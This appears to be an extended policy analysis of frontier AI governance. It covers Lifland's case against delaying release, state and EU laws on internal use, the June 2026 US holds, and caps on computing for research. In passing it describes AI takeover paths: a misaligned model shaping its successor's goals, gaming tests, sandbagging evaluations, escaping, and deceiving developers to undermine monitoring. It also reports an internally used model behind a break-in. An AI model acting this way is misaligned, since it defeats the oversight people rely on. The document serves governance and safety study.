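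In Lifland's argument, a company puts a model to work on its own research, the model builds a more capable successor, and the company releases it. If the successor is motivated and able to take over, it does so then. Otherwise the company puts it to work on research and the cycle repeats. Although the takeover would follow a release, Lifland thinks that testing the successor before release will probably come too late once a model with bad goals has full control of the research, because that model shapes the successor's goals while building it. In *AI 2027*, the scenario he helped to write, a system called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which shares neither its makers' goals nor the public's. By December company and government leaders defer to Agent-5, although it doesn't kill anyone until 2030.

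Lifland also argues that holding back release gives the public and its representatives less time to understand what AI can do, and lets fewer people share the power it gives. Outside researchers, he adds, can't study the best models or use them to make AI safer. He doubts that giving access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, would make up for this, because he thinks much of the benefit comes from ordinary people seeing the technology for themselves.

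The first half of the argument depends on a model that can run AI research by itself, and the agents that Kirgis and colleagues and Epoch AI tested this year couldn't do that. The second half already applies, since Anthropic lengthened the public's wait when it held back Mythos, though people still chose the research directions inside the company. Lifland also has to assume that a company's staff couldn't find and correct bad goals in the successor before using it. That seems a fair assumption about a model much better at research than its overseers, but a weaker one about the models of 2026.

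The most obvious objection is misuse, since a released model could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Lifland accepts that delaying the first models that pose a real risk of this probably makes people safer in the short term. He is unsure about the effect over one to five years, because access to the model also helps more defenders prepare. He thinks biology favours attackers more than hacking does, but that developers can train models to refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders. He takes seriously a policy of always keeping the public well behind, so that defenders have a permanent head start. This would be very expensive and need unusual discipline, and society would be unprepared for any sudden jump in what the public could use. He judged the risk of catastrophe from models at Mythos's level to be quite low.

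Good testing might let a developer release safe models promptly and withhold dangerous ones, but Lifland doubts that a developer could hold back a misaligned model far more able than people. Such a model might behave well in order to pass the tests, or outmanoeuvre the people arguing for delay. Competitors and customers would press for its release, and the model might escape or someone might steal it. These are reasons to check models before they start doing research. Testing before release is still useful because it can catch a model that has no plans of its own but would be dangerous in a criminal's hands.

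Lifland thinks the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that it speeds up others' research. Rivals can use the model for their research or distil it, which brings powerful AI sooner and shrinks the leader's lead. He guesses that the benefits of release outweigh this drawback, and hopes that safeguards against using models for frontier AI research will reduce it. Giving other companies wider access eases his worry about one company having too much power but adds to his worry about speed. His case for release should be less persuasive to someone who thinks a long lead would let the front-runner slow down and be careful than to someone who thinks the front-runner would just pull further ahead.

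The last objection, a political one, is that delaying release might be a bad rule that leads to better ones, because a government that has delayed a product may go on to limit research. Lifland thinks this is quite possible and depends on the circumstances, and he asks people who support delays for this reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

He published the essay with little editing, called its recommendation tentative, and wrote that he could easily change his mind. One reader thought he had understated his case, because a model in internal use might be much more likely to take over than a released one. That would be a further reason to restrict internal use, but not a reason to release sooner. Lifland would go further and have companies release models close to automating AI research before their own researchers use them.

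### Making internal models available to competitors

A proposal for "internal model transparency" is meant to weaken the motive for automating AI research. It would require a company that starts using a new model internally to offer it to researchers at competing companies. Suppose that Anthropic's models are better at coding and Google DeepMind's are better at science. Anthropic can use its coding model to build a better science model and catch up. Under the proposal, DeepMind's researchers would have the same coding model, and might use it better because they know more about science. Each company would then have less reason to spend heavily on models that do AI research, and could wait for others to build them.

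The rule would also make it harder for one company to get far ahead, and would let rivals' safety teams examine a model that the public can't see. In July 2026, an OpenAI model that was only being used internally was behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff at Anthropic or DeepMind might have noticed the danger earlier if they had been able to test the model.

The AI Futures Project has a more ambitious plan, *AI 2040*, under which companies would publish every improvement in their algorithms. That would need an international agreement and extensive inspection. Sharing finished models would require much less, and a government could begin with companies in its own country. But Chinese companies could then keep automating their research while American companies gave up some of their lead.

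In the short run, the proposal would probably speed up AI progress overall, because companies that had fallen behind would get the leader's best research tool. Its supporters acknowledge this serious weakness. On the figures in the table above, a company that relied on public models six months old would go from a speedup of 1.5 to 2.8 in June 2028. Most large rivals have good models of their own, so they would gain less. Rivals could also distil the shared models unless the rule and its safeguards prevented this.

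It is also unclear how much the motive would weaken. Companies would still want to build coding models because they earn a lot of money from them. A company with more chips than its rivals could also get more out of a shared model. Free-riding would slow research only if the leading companies' spending cuts outweighed the other companies' gains.

Enforcement would also be difficult. A company could charge competitors an absurd price or give them a weakened version of its model. It could also keep its best model within a small team and claim that it hadn't really put the model into internal use. Regulators would have to know which model the staff were using, and the US government doesn't currently have the technical ability to check. They would also have to decide which companies qualified for access.

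*Model access for third-parties* proposes a narrower option, in which companies would give outside safety researchers, auditors and similar groups access to their best internal models. It deliberately excludes competing developers. This would help with safety research and outside scrutiny without giving rivals a tool for building better models, but it wouldn't give the public the direct experience that Lifland values. Access would still depend on the companies' goodwill, and perhaps on the government's. One commenter warned that outside researchers may now need official approval to use an unreleased frontier model, which they didn't need when OpenAI was giving out access to an early version of GPT-4.

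## Laws and government orders that act on release

Four laws now set rules for the most capable AI models: the European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lifland's *Beware delaying public deployment* lists the EU, California and New York laws among measures that delay public release or might later do so.

To add these laws to a takeoff model, a modeller needs to know how long each one delays the release of a finished AI model and how much it slows the developer's internal use of it. For the three state laws, both figures are close to zero. Developers have to publish safety plans, assess risks and report accidents, but they can release a model as soon as the paperwork is ready and can use it internally before that. The EU's law may delay a European release by some weeks. The most visible government delays of 2026 came from the US federal government in June,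 when an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two models and the White House asked OpenAI to hold back another.

### The three state laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. He had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

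The three texts share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same two thresholds. A model trained with less computation falls outside all three laws, however capable it is.

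All three define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the third party gets it mainly to help develop or evaluate the model. This definition is broader than public release. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview in this sense when it gave the model to its Project Glasswing partners. But a developer's own staff are not a third party, so internal use never counts as deployment.

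| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Before developing or running a model in the state | Nothing | File a company statement; renew it every two years | File a company statement; renew it every year |
| On release | Publish a transparency report by the same day | Publish a transparency report by the same day | Publish a transparency report by the same day |
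| For internal use | Cover it in a public safety framework; send a risk summary every three months | Cover it in a public safety framework; send a risk summary every three months | Send a risk summary every three months; cover it in a public safety framework from 2028 |
| After a critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

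The transparency report describes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report, and Anthropic and OpenAI already publish system cards with their main models. The reporting requirement therefore delays a release only if the assessments aren't finished, and a developer can work on those while still testing the model.

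New York and Illinois laws also cover development. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. The statement only has to give the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, unless officials ask for more. Neither law makes the filing depend on how capable or safe the model is. Illinois can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it lacks a current statement.

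### What the state laws require for internal use

These laws also cover unreleased models. A large developer's framework has to explain how the company reviews risks before it decides to use a model "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable chance that a model's development, storage, use or deployment contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

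Every three months, developers send the state confidential risk summaries that cover only internal use. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require officials to agree to it. Reports of critical safety incidents must note any link to internal use. Developers must report a model that deceives them to undermine monitoring, outside a test, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, and this could happen even if no customer has used the model.

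These duties aim to prevent disasters, and none of them limits the pace of research. A developer that assesses the risks, sends its summaries and follows its own framework can use a model to develop its successor as much as it likes. None of the three laws lets officials forbid this, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving government the power to block internal training and use.

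A demanding framework could still slow a company down, because the law requires the company to follow the framework it publishes. If Anthropic's framework required a review like the 24-hour one it gave Mythos Preview, skipping that review would break the law. But a company could rewrite its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, while Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

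Illinois's law does more than the other two to check whether developers do what they promise. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the law's annual independent audits the most significant difference between the three laws. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied, including with the parts of its framework on internal use. The developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audits start in 2028. If Lifland and his colleagues are right to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, the first audits will come after AI has taken over most of the research.

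Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, April 2025) examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU to see whether they could already apply to internal use. It found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions expressly included internal use. The three state laws rule out this broad reading of "deploy" and cover internal use under separate duties. The finding therefore matters most where the wording is still unsettled, as it is in the EU.

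### What the EU requires before release

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". By default, these are models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 and became enforceable a year later. Developers of models already on sale when the duties took effect have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

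A developer can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The main trigger in its Safety and Security chapter is "placing on the market". Before then, a signatory must identify the model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. It must also confirm its safety framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, and no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission.

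Those two weeks are the closest any of the four laws comes to a fixed delay. A company with a framework from an earlier model can probably reuse most of it, so the practical delay depends on how long the risk assessment takes and what it finds. A modeller could enter a delay of a few weeks for Europe and none elsewhere.

The Code also applies before release. Its signatories promise to run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points such as a given amount of training compute, a stage of development or wider user access. Their frameworks must account for models they are still developing or using internally, and include an estimate of when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have now. The EU's AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework. But the Code requires the detailed report on each model, with its test results, when the signatory places that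 model on the market.

### Where internal use can escape

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the EU, California and New York rules and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025. It identifies three gaps that could let a model in internal use avoid the oversight lawmakers intended.

#### Unclear scope

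California and New York require a risk review before "extensive" internal use but don't define "extensive." A developer could measure this by the number of staff with access, the hours of use or the share of code that the model writes, and each measure would give a different deadline for the review. In February 2026, a company might reasonably have called its engineers' first weeks with a new model a test rather than extensive use.

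Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers a model that never leaves its developer. The Act applies to general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. It applies to AI systems, which combine a model with the software that makes it usable, when a company sells them or puts them into service, including for its own use. Under a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An in-house coding agent is a model built into a system, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most models doing real work inside a developer.

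The Act exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development on a model before its release or first use. A developer could object on these grounds, but Kwon and Casper, relying partly on Pistillo, read both exemptions narrowly. On their reading, the first covers something like a deliberately flawed model built for safety researchers to study, but not an agent that speeds up work on a commercial product. The second ends once a model is in service, even if it is used to develop the next model.

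The disagreement is over whether using one model to build another is research or ordinary business activity. In practice it is both. Kwon and Casper's reading fits the purpose of the Act better because, as Pistillo notes, the Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. The Act applies to companies established in the EU and systems whose output people use there, so a developer whose research agents run in the United States could also argue that it meets neither condition and the Act does not apply.

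The federal bill would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and models on request, whether or not they released anything. But it would ban only deployment without compliance, and it defines deployment as letting a system out of the developer's custody. A company that ignored the requests and kept its model in its own custody would not face the ban.

#### Systems that keep changing

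A regulator can examine each version of a product, but a model in internal use can change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains, connects to new tools and fits into new workflows throughout February. By March it may be able to do much more, although no single change was large enough to trigger a new disclosure. In California and New York, the company writes the criteria for a substantial change. The EU's Code names some triggers, including new tools and more computing for inference, but the company decides whether its earlier safety case still holds.

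This gap would widen during a takeoff. At the four-month doubling time from METR's original tests, the length of tasks the best models can complete grows by about 70% between two quarterly summaries and eightfold between two annual reviews of the framework. If the research loop accelerated, each summary would be further out of date when it arrived.

#### Regulators who can't see inside

When a company sells a model, regulators can learn about it from customers, journalists, outside researchers and competitors. They have none of these sources for a model that only the company's staff use. Kwon and Casper point out that officials can demand detailed information only from companies the law covers, but they need some of that information, such as how much computing power a company used, to tell whether the law covers it.

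New York's filing requirement tells officials which companies are covered, but not which models those companies are running. The quarterly summaries tell officials more, but they contain only the company's own account, without the underlying test results, and neither California nor New York has a way to check it. Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. California, unlike New York, protects employees who report dangers, which matters because an insider may be the only person who knows about them. Kwon and Casper note that, by contrast, American nuclear regulators keep inspectors at the plants, and drug companies have to submit their trial plans before they start testing.

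Illinois passed its law after the paper came out. The law's audits fill part of this gap, but an auditor who visits once a year will still see little of what happens between visits.

Kwon and Casper discuss, among other remedies, a ban on releasing models until a company shows that it has followed the rules for internal use. Such a ban would use a restriction on release to influence research, so a modeller could no longer treat the two as separate. Its effect would depend on how much the company wanted to sell. It would work well on OpenAI, which needs the revenue, and poorly on a company that planned to keep its best models to itself, the case that worried Stix and colleagues.

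Kwon and Casper also suggest applying the rules based on what a system does, for example whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive equipment. The rules could instead apply once a company's internal use of a model passes a fixed limit. Regulators could check a fixed limit more easily, but it might catch harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

### The American holds of June 2026

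On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both models because of a government export-control order issued that day. The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI decided to release it in stages. By 29 June, according to Axios, Mythos 5 was available again on a limited basis, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress". Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July.

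The end of the GPT-5.6 hold is harder to date because the model was released in stages. Some outside researchers had it by July, when Kirgis and colleagues published a test of research agents in which they used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic received a legal order about who could have access, which also applied to foreign nationals on its own staff. OpenAI received a request about the timing of a launch, and nothing in Axios's account suggests that it applied to OpenAI's employees. The order on Anthropic was therefore the only one of the four laws and two holds that kept some of a developer's own staff from using a model. It excluded them by nationality, whether or not they were working on the next model.

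There is little evidence of what happened inside the companies. Lifland wrote, in passing and without evidence, that the order may have delayed Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5 but didn't delay development. This is plausible, because Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February and American employees could presumably keep using the newer models. At OpenAI, a model available only to insiders was behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, so the company was running unreleased models soon after the White House made its request.

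The order could have delayed Anthropic's research by 19 days at most, if it had stopped all research for as long as the public went without Fable 5. It only took the newest model away from part of the staff, so the delay was probably a few days at most. Anthropic had already kept the public waiting 15 weeks out of caution.

A longer hold could slow research if it gave companies less reason to hurry. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, told Axios that AI companies had been on a "treadmill" of overtaking each other's models, and that this competition had helped to drive rapid progress. But Stix and colleagues expect competition to continue in private, and a company that can't see its rivals' best models might hurry more out of fear. A hold of a few weeks is too short to show which would happen. It also leaves Chinese developers free to release and research as before.

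### Late releases in Europe

The best data on how regulation delays AI models come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a technical report from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. For 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, the researchers compared arrival in the EU and the UK with arrival in the United States. Companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK.

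The researchers then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of the 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 cases mainly to regulation, chiefly data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more obstacles than text models. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or missing support for a language. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, so the researchers suggest that the EU had more delays because it enforced its rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models.

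The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. That is weak evidence about its future effect, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the eight years studied and nobody could yet enforce them. Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies withheld no publicly released model from either market, although they gave some models, such as Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. The researchers concluded that American national security policy may now be a bigger obstacle to Europe's access than European regulation.

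These figures are of very little use for estimating the speed of research in a takeoff model. The four companies do much of their research in the United States, and their staff can use a model whether or not customers in Paris can buy it. A late European launch doesn't reduce the developer's stock of chips, and it delays sales in only one region. The best models were also rarely late. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. Software developers in the EU could use that model through Anthropic's API from the first day.

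Even on pessimistic assumptions, such a wait would delay a company's research only slightly. Suppose a company with OpenAI's finances earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, loses all of it for 71 days, and cuts its research computing by 10% in response. With λ at 0.6, its software improves about 6% more slowly during those days, which leaves it about four days behind. The actual delay would be much shorter, because customers could keep paying for older models and the company could draw on savings.

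The comparison with the United States also misses some delays. If a rule or a company's own caution holds a model back everywhere, Europe gets it at the same time as America and the data show no delay. Anthropic, for example, kept Mythos Preview off general sale everywhere. The data also contain no dates for first internal use, so they can't show whether the gap between staff access and public access has grown.

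## Capping the computing that goes to capability research

Laws and orders that restrict release leave most of a developer's researchers free to keep using its newest models. A cap on research computing instead lets the developer sell any model it has but requires it to use most of its chips for customers and other purposes, which leaves fewer for experiments, training and research agents. In the software progress equation, a cap lowers C, the computing for capability research, while a release ban leaves C unchanged or raises it.

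### Two designs from 2026

The design in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) would require a developer to use at least 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. At most 5% would remain for capability research, compared with 66% in Dean and Larsen's example of a developer's computing. A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, because the developer would have to leave any chip that wasn't serving customers idle. The group suggested such a pause as a stopgap that the US government could impose with almost no preparation while it worked out something more lasting.

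The safety minimum would direct some of the freed chips to safety research, but a regulator would have trouble enforcing it. Much research helps both safety and capability, and a company knows far better than the regulator how much its work contributes to each. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of work done on the safety chips. A company that used those chips for capability research would then have to share what it learned with all its competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

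Publication could also make the research less useful, since a company may not want its safety staff to experiment on production code that would then leak. The group therefore proposed a first minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capability research. Auditors would approve exceptions to publication. The minimum would rise to about 25% once the arrangement was producing safety results without much capability progress.

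In November, Dean and Larsen instead proposed a single limit. From January 2027, capability research could take no more than 15% of a developer's computing, and the company could divide the rest as it liked. They illustrated the idea with a milder reallocation, in which capability research falls from 66% to 20%, service to customers rises from 19% to 51%, and safeguard classifiers and other research each rise from 4% to 11%.

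### From a share of chips to months of delay

Users of the AI Futures Model represent a cap by reducing the computing available for AI development. The forecasters applied the August design from the Automated Coder onwards, once with Kokotajlo's median settings and once with Lifland's. They assumed that published safety research would help capability as much as another 5% of computing, equal to a fifth of the safety computing, so the research loop got 10% in all. The same calculation also represents a rule that reserves at least 90% of computing for customers and has no safety requirement.

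The November cap needs no such addition, because it also covers work that helps both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

The toy case shows roughly where such numbers come from. With λ at 0.6, cutting research's share of computing from 66% to 15% leaves (15/66)^0.6, or about 41%, of the original speed of software progress. The table extends this calculation to other shares, and its third column uses the earlier formula for the length of takeoff on a reduced and fixed supply of chips. These are rough calculations with the toy values, not results from the AI Futures Model.

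| Computing for capability research | Initial speed of software progress | Length of takeoff if the developer gets no more chips | Longest possible delay if its chips grow 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% (no cap) | 100% | 1 | none |
| 20% (Dean and Larsen's milder example) | 49% | 2.4 times as long | 14 months |
| 15% (November cap) | 41% | 3 times as long | 17 months |
| 10% (August design, with spillover from safety work) | 32% | 4 times as long | 22 months |
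| 5% (August design, without spillover) | 21% | 6.6 times as long | 30 months |

The last column depends on how fast the developer's stock of chips is growing. A developer that cuts its research share from 66% to 15% keeps less than a quarter of its research chips. If its total stock grows 2.8-fold a year, the rate in ronbodkin's adaptation of the AI Futures Model, it had that many research chips about 17 months earlier. After the cut, its research computing grows at the same rate as it would have without the cap, but stays about 17 months behind. Its software is better than it was 17 months earlier, so its progress can't fall more than about 17 months behind.

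Dean and Larsen's one-year estimate is within that limit. Capping research at a fixed percentage of a fast-growing stock of computing delays progress for a while, after which it continues at nearly its old speed. If computing grew more slowly, the same cap would cause a longer delay.

The AI Futures Project observed that starting the cap earlier delays the Automated Coder more but lengthens the takeoff after it less. Its members agreed that companies should slow down sharply around the time the Automated Coder arrives, which their median forecasts in August put between 2027 and 2030. They disagreed about whether companies should slow down immediately.

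Foreign competitors also limit how much time a national cap can gain. In August the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at four to eight months. It thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped altogether, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. A US-only cap that delayed American companies by a year could use up most of that margin. Dean and Larsen think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate a longer-lasting agreement.

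### Checking how a developer uses its chips

A cap requires someone to measure how computing is split between capability research and other work. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal for verified compute disclosure, a company would keep a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the type of work, the chips and hours used, who started the job, and any model or data involved. If a coding agent launched an experiment, the experiment's entry would link to the agent. Entries for customer traffic would also note whether the company later trained on it.

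The company would then convert the hours on different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, partly with AI classifiers and partly by hand. Every two weeks or so it would publish the split, its method, an estimate of the error and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as something other than capability research. It would choose these at random, with larger projects more likely to appear.

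A random sample would expose large-scale cheating but could miss small amounts. If a tenth of the computing in the sampled category went to capability research, and each description were honest enough to reveal it, 30 draws would miss it only about 4% of the time. If the share were 2%, they would miss it more than half the time.

An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies publish it first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial disclosures or under a regulation with serious penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully when the penalties for a false statement are severe.

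Misclassified research is one of the failures that worry Dean and Larsen most. An experiment on how to monitor a model may also teach the company how to train a better one, and such projects can end up in the permitted category without anyone lying. Dean and Larsen think the exact boundary matters little as long as the company can't get large capability gains from permitted research.

A developer could also let an outside contractor use its models to generate training data or run practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and then buy back the best results. In the logs, this would look like service to a customer, and under the August design it would count towards the 70% minimum. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside. An auditor would find compliance hard to check if the developer had promised a customer not to keep transcripts,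 because the logs would then show how much text passed through the model but not what it said.

A company could also get around a cap by training on its customers' conversations. The August design would ban this. Dean and Larsen would allow it but count the traffic as capability research, which gives the company a reason to limit how much it uses.

A company that expects a cap could also generate training data in advance. This would save some of its permitted research computing under a 15% cap and give it a head start at the end of a pause. The AI Futures Project also expects human engineers to keep making inference more efficient during a pause, so the same chips could run more research agents once it ended. Neither loophole would let the company train a new frontier model during the pause.

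Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method wouldn't work against companies determined to cheat, but they estimate that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even then. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reports 15% might use 21%, and its software would improve about 22% faster than the cap allows. The same error would matter more under the August design, where a company limited to 5% could be using 11%.

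Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, calls limits of this kind easy to measure and agree to, but fairly easy to game. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he proposes eventually combining them with safety standards that companies must meet before developing further, and with limits on how much progress they may make at a time. Those other rules would probably need much of the same checking. Lifland argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that a company can evade almost any limit on research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. He included rules that don't mention computing, such as waiting periods before a new model may be used for research.

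### Where the chips for safety research come from

Requiring a minimum amount of computing for safety research does not by itself slow the research loop, because the developer may take the chips from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines which use of computing should shrink. Its model follows a single developer from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total computing doubles every six months.

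*pace of capability = φ × (x × K)^0.5*

In the equation, K is the developer's total computing, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ measures how good its current model is at research. Gan assumes that φ rises tenfold over the takeoff. The customers' share doesn't appear in the equation, so if the developer moves chips from customers to safety research, x stays at 50% and the developer reaches every capability level on the original date.

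That result also requires K to stay the same. Gan takes the growth of computing as given. That assumption is reasonable over 18 months for a company with Anthropic's long contracts and savings, but OpenAI might lose some chips before the takeoff ended if its service to customers fell sharply.

A customer minimum raises the opposite problem, because the developer has to find buyers for much more service. Estimates that Gan cites suggest that a 1% cut in the price of using a language model increases use by only slightly more than 1%, at least in the short run. A developer that cut its prices to fill 70% of its chips might therefore earn little more than before. Customers may respond more strongly over time, and Anthropic has said that demand for its computing has usually exceeded supply. A cap need not reduce income as a release ban does, but investors would get less of the research loop that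 some of them are paying for.

#### The catastrophe figures

Gan defines a catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the danger builds up each month that a model of a given ability is in use, and part comes with each gain in ability, however fast it arrives. Safety research reduces both by adding to a stock of safety knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger at any moment by e^(−S).

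At full speed the chance of catastrophe is 75%. It falls to 58% if the developer raises safety research from 5% to 14.8% of its computing throughout and takes all the extra from customers. It falls to 51% if the developer does more of the safety research early, with the same total loss to customers. Under this second policy, safety research starts with more than a third of all computing and is back to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Early safety work protects against nearly all of the danger to come, and customers lose less because there are fewer chips and weaker models at that stage. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same kind of policy reduces it to 14%.

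None of these policies delays any capability level. Under each, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the service they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth.

The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% from an illustrative example in the AI Futures Project's August post. He then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the chance to 40%, a figure from the same example. This implies that a year of safety research at the ordinary 5% share removes about 64% of all later danger. That is a large effect to assume, and it accounts for much of the fall from 75% to 51%. The main calculation also assumes that lessons from early models keep their full value for much stronger ones, and that the danger ends when the takeoff does. If the lessons lose value as models get stronger, early safety work would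 achieve less.

#### When research should give up chips too

Cutting capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of ability, but it also keeps dangerous models in use for longer and delays the better service customers would get at the end of the takeoff. With the loss to customers held at 11.5%, allowing cuts to research improves Gan's best policies by less than one percentage point. With a loss six times as large, it reduces the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 21%. That assumes that after the takeoff customers can use all the chips research no longer needs. If they can't, they lose less from the delay, and cuts to research look better.

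The answer also depends on research's starting share of computing. If that share is above about 64%, cutting it by one point causes so little delay that it is better to take the chips from research than from customers, however much computing customers could use later. Gan calculates from Anthropic's share registration that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That includes free users and the staff's own use, so the true research share could be below 64%. In Dean and Larsen's example, research takes 66%, just above the threshold. For a developer like that one, Gan's model supports taking the chips from capability research, although his headline figures assume they come from customers.

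Gan also tested how much a regulator would lose by committing to a fixed split before knowing how safety research works, compared with a regulator who knew. The loss was at most 0.15 percentage points if safety research did not advance capability, but could reach 5.9 points if it did. The AI Futures Project's allowance for this spillover, an extra 5% of computing, is therefore an important assumption, and it is based on judgement rather than measurement.

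### Slowing down early or late

The AI Futures Project itself raised the main objection to a constant cap. Most of the extra time comes while AI is still relatively weak, but the group thinks time is most valuable late in the takeoff, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI could help with safety research and government.

Gan's equation produces the same pattern. A developer that halves its research share starts at 71% of the full-speed pace, but by the end of the takeoff it progresses at about 90% of the pace an unrestricted developer would have at the same level of ability. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) explains, for the same model, that a developer that slows down reaches each later level with more computing. Halving the share therefore delays the end of the takeoff by about four months, compared with seven and a half months if the stock of chips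 didn't grow. If the developer instead cuts its share from 66% to 15%, the pace starts at 48% of normal and rises to 81%, and the total delay is about nine months.

A regulator could tighten the cap as the developer gets more chips. To hold research computing constant while the total grows 2.8-fold a year, a 15% cap would have to fall to about 5% after one year and 2% after two. Both shares are smaller than Dean and Larsen's 6% error. The August design would let the government adjust the minimums based on the measured abilities of internal models, though companies might train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by giving a model extra training on research tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

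The other approach is to limit risk directly. The AI Futures Project proposed that outside assessors with employee-level access estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe in the coming period. The government would average their estimates and require each company to stay below a monthly limit. In the group's example, three companies are each allowed a risk of about 1% a month. Over 17 months, that adds up to roughly a 40% chance of AI takeover, compared with 75% at full speed. The group acknowledged that this is enormously high by aviation standards, and that even 1% a month might be extremely hard to achieve.

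A limit on risk would reward precautions that a limit on chips would not. A company could lower its estimated risk by choosing a safer but less efficient kind of model, monitoring its research agents more closely, or withdrawing a model it had caught trying to shape its successor's goals. It could also move faster when it had good evidence of safety. In August the AI Futures Project thought a well-run limit on risk would be the best of the options it considered.

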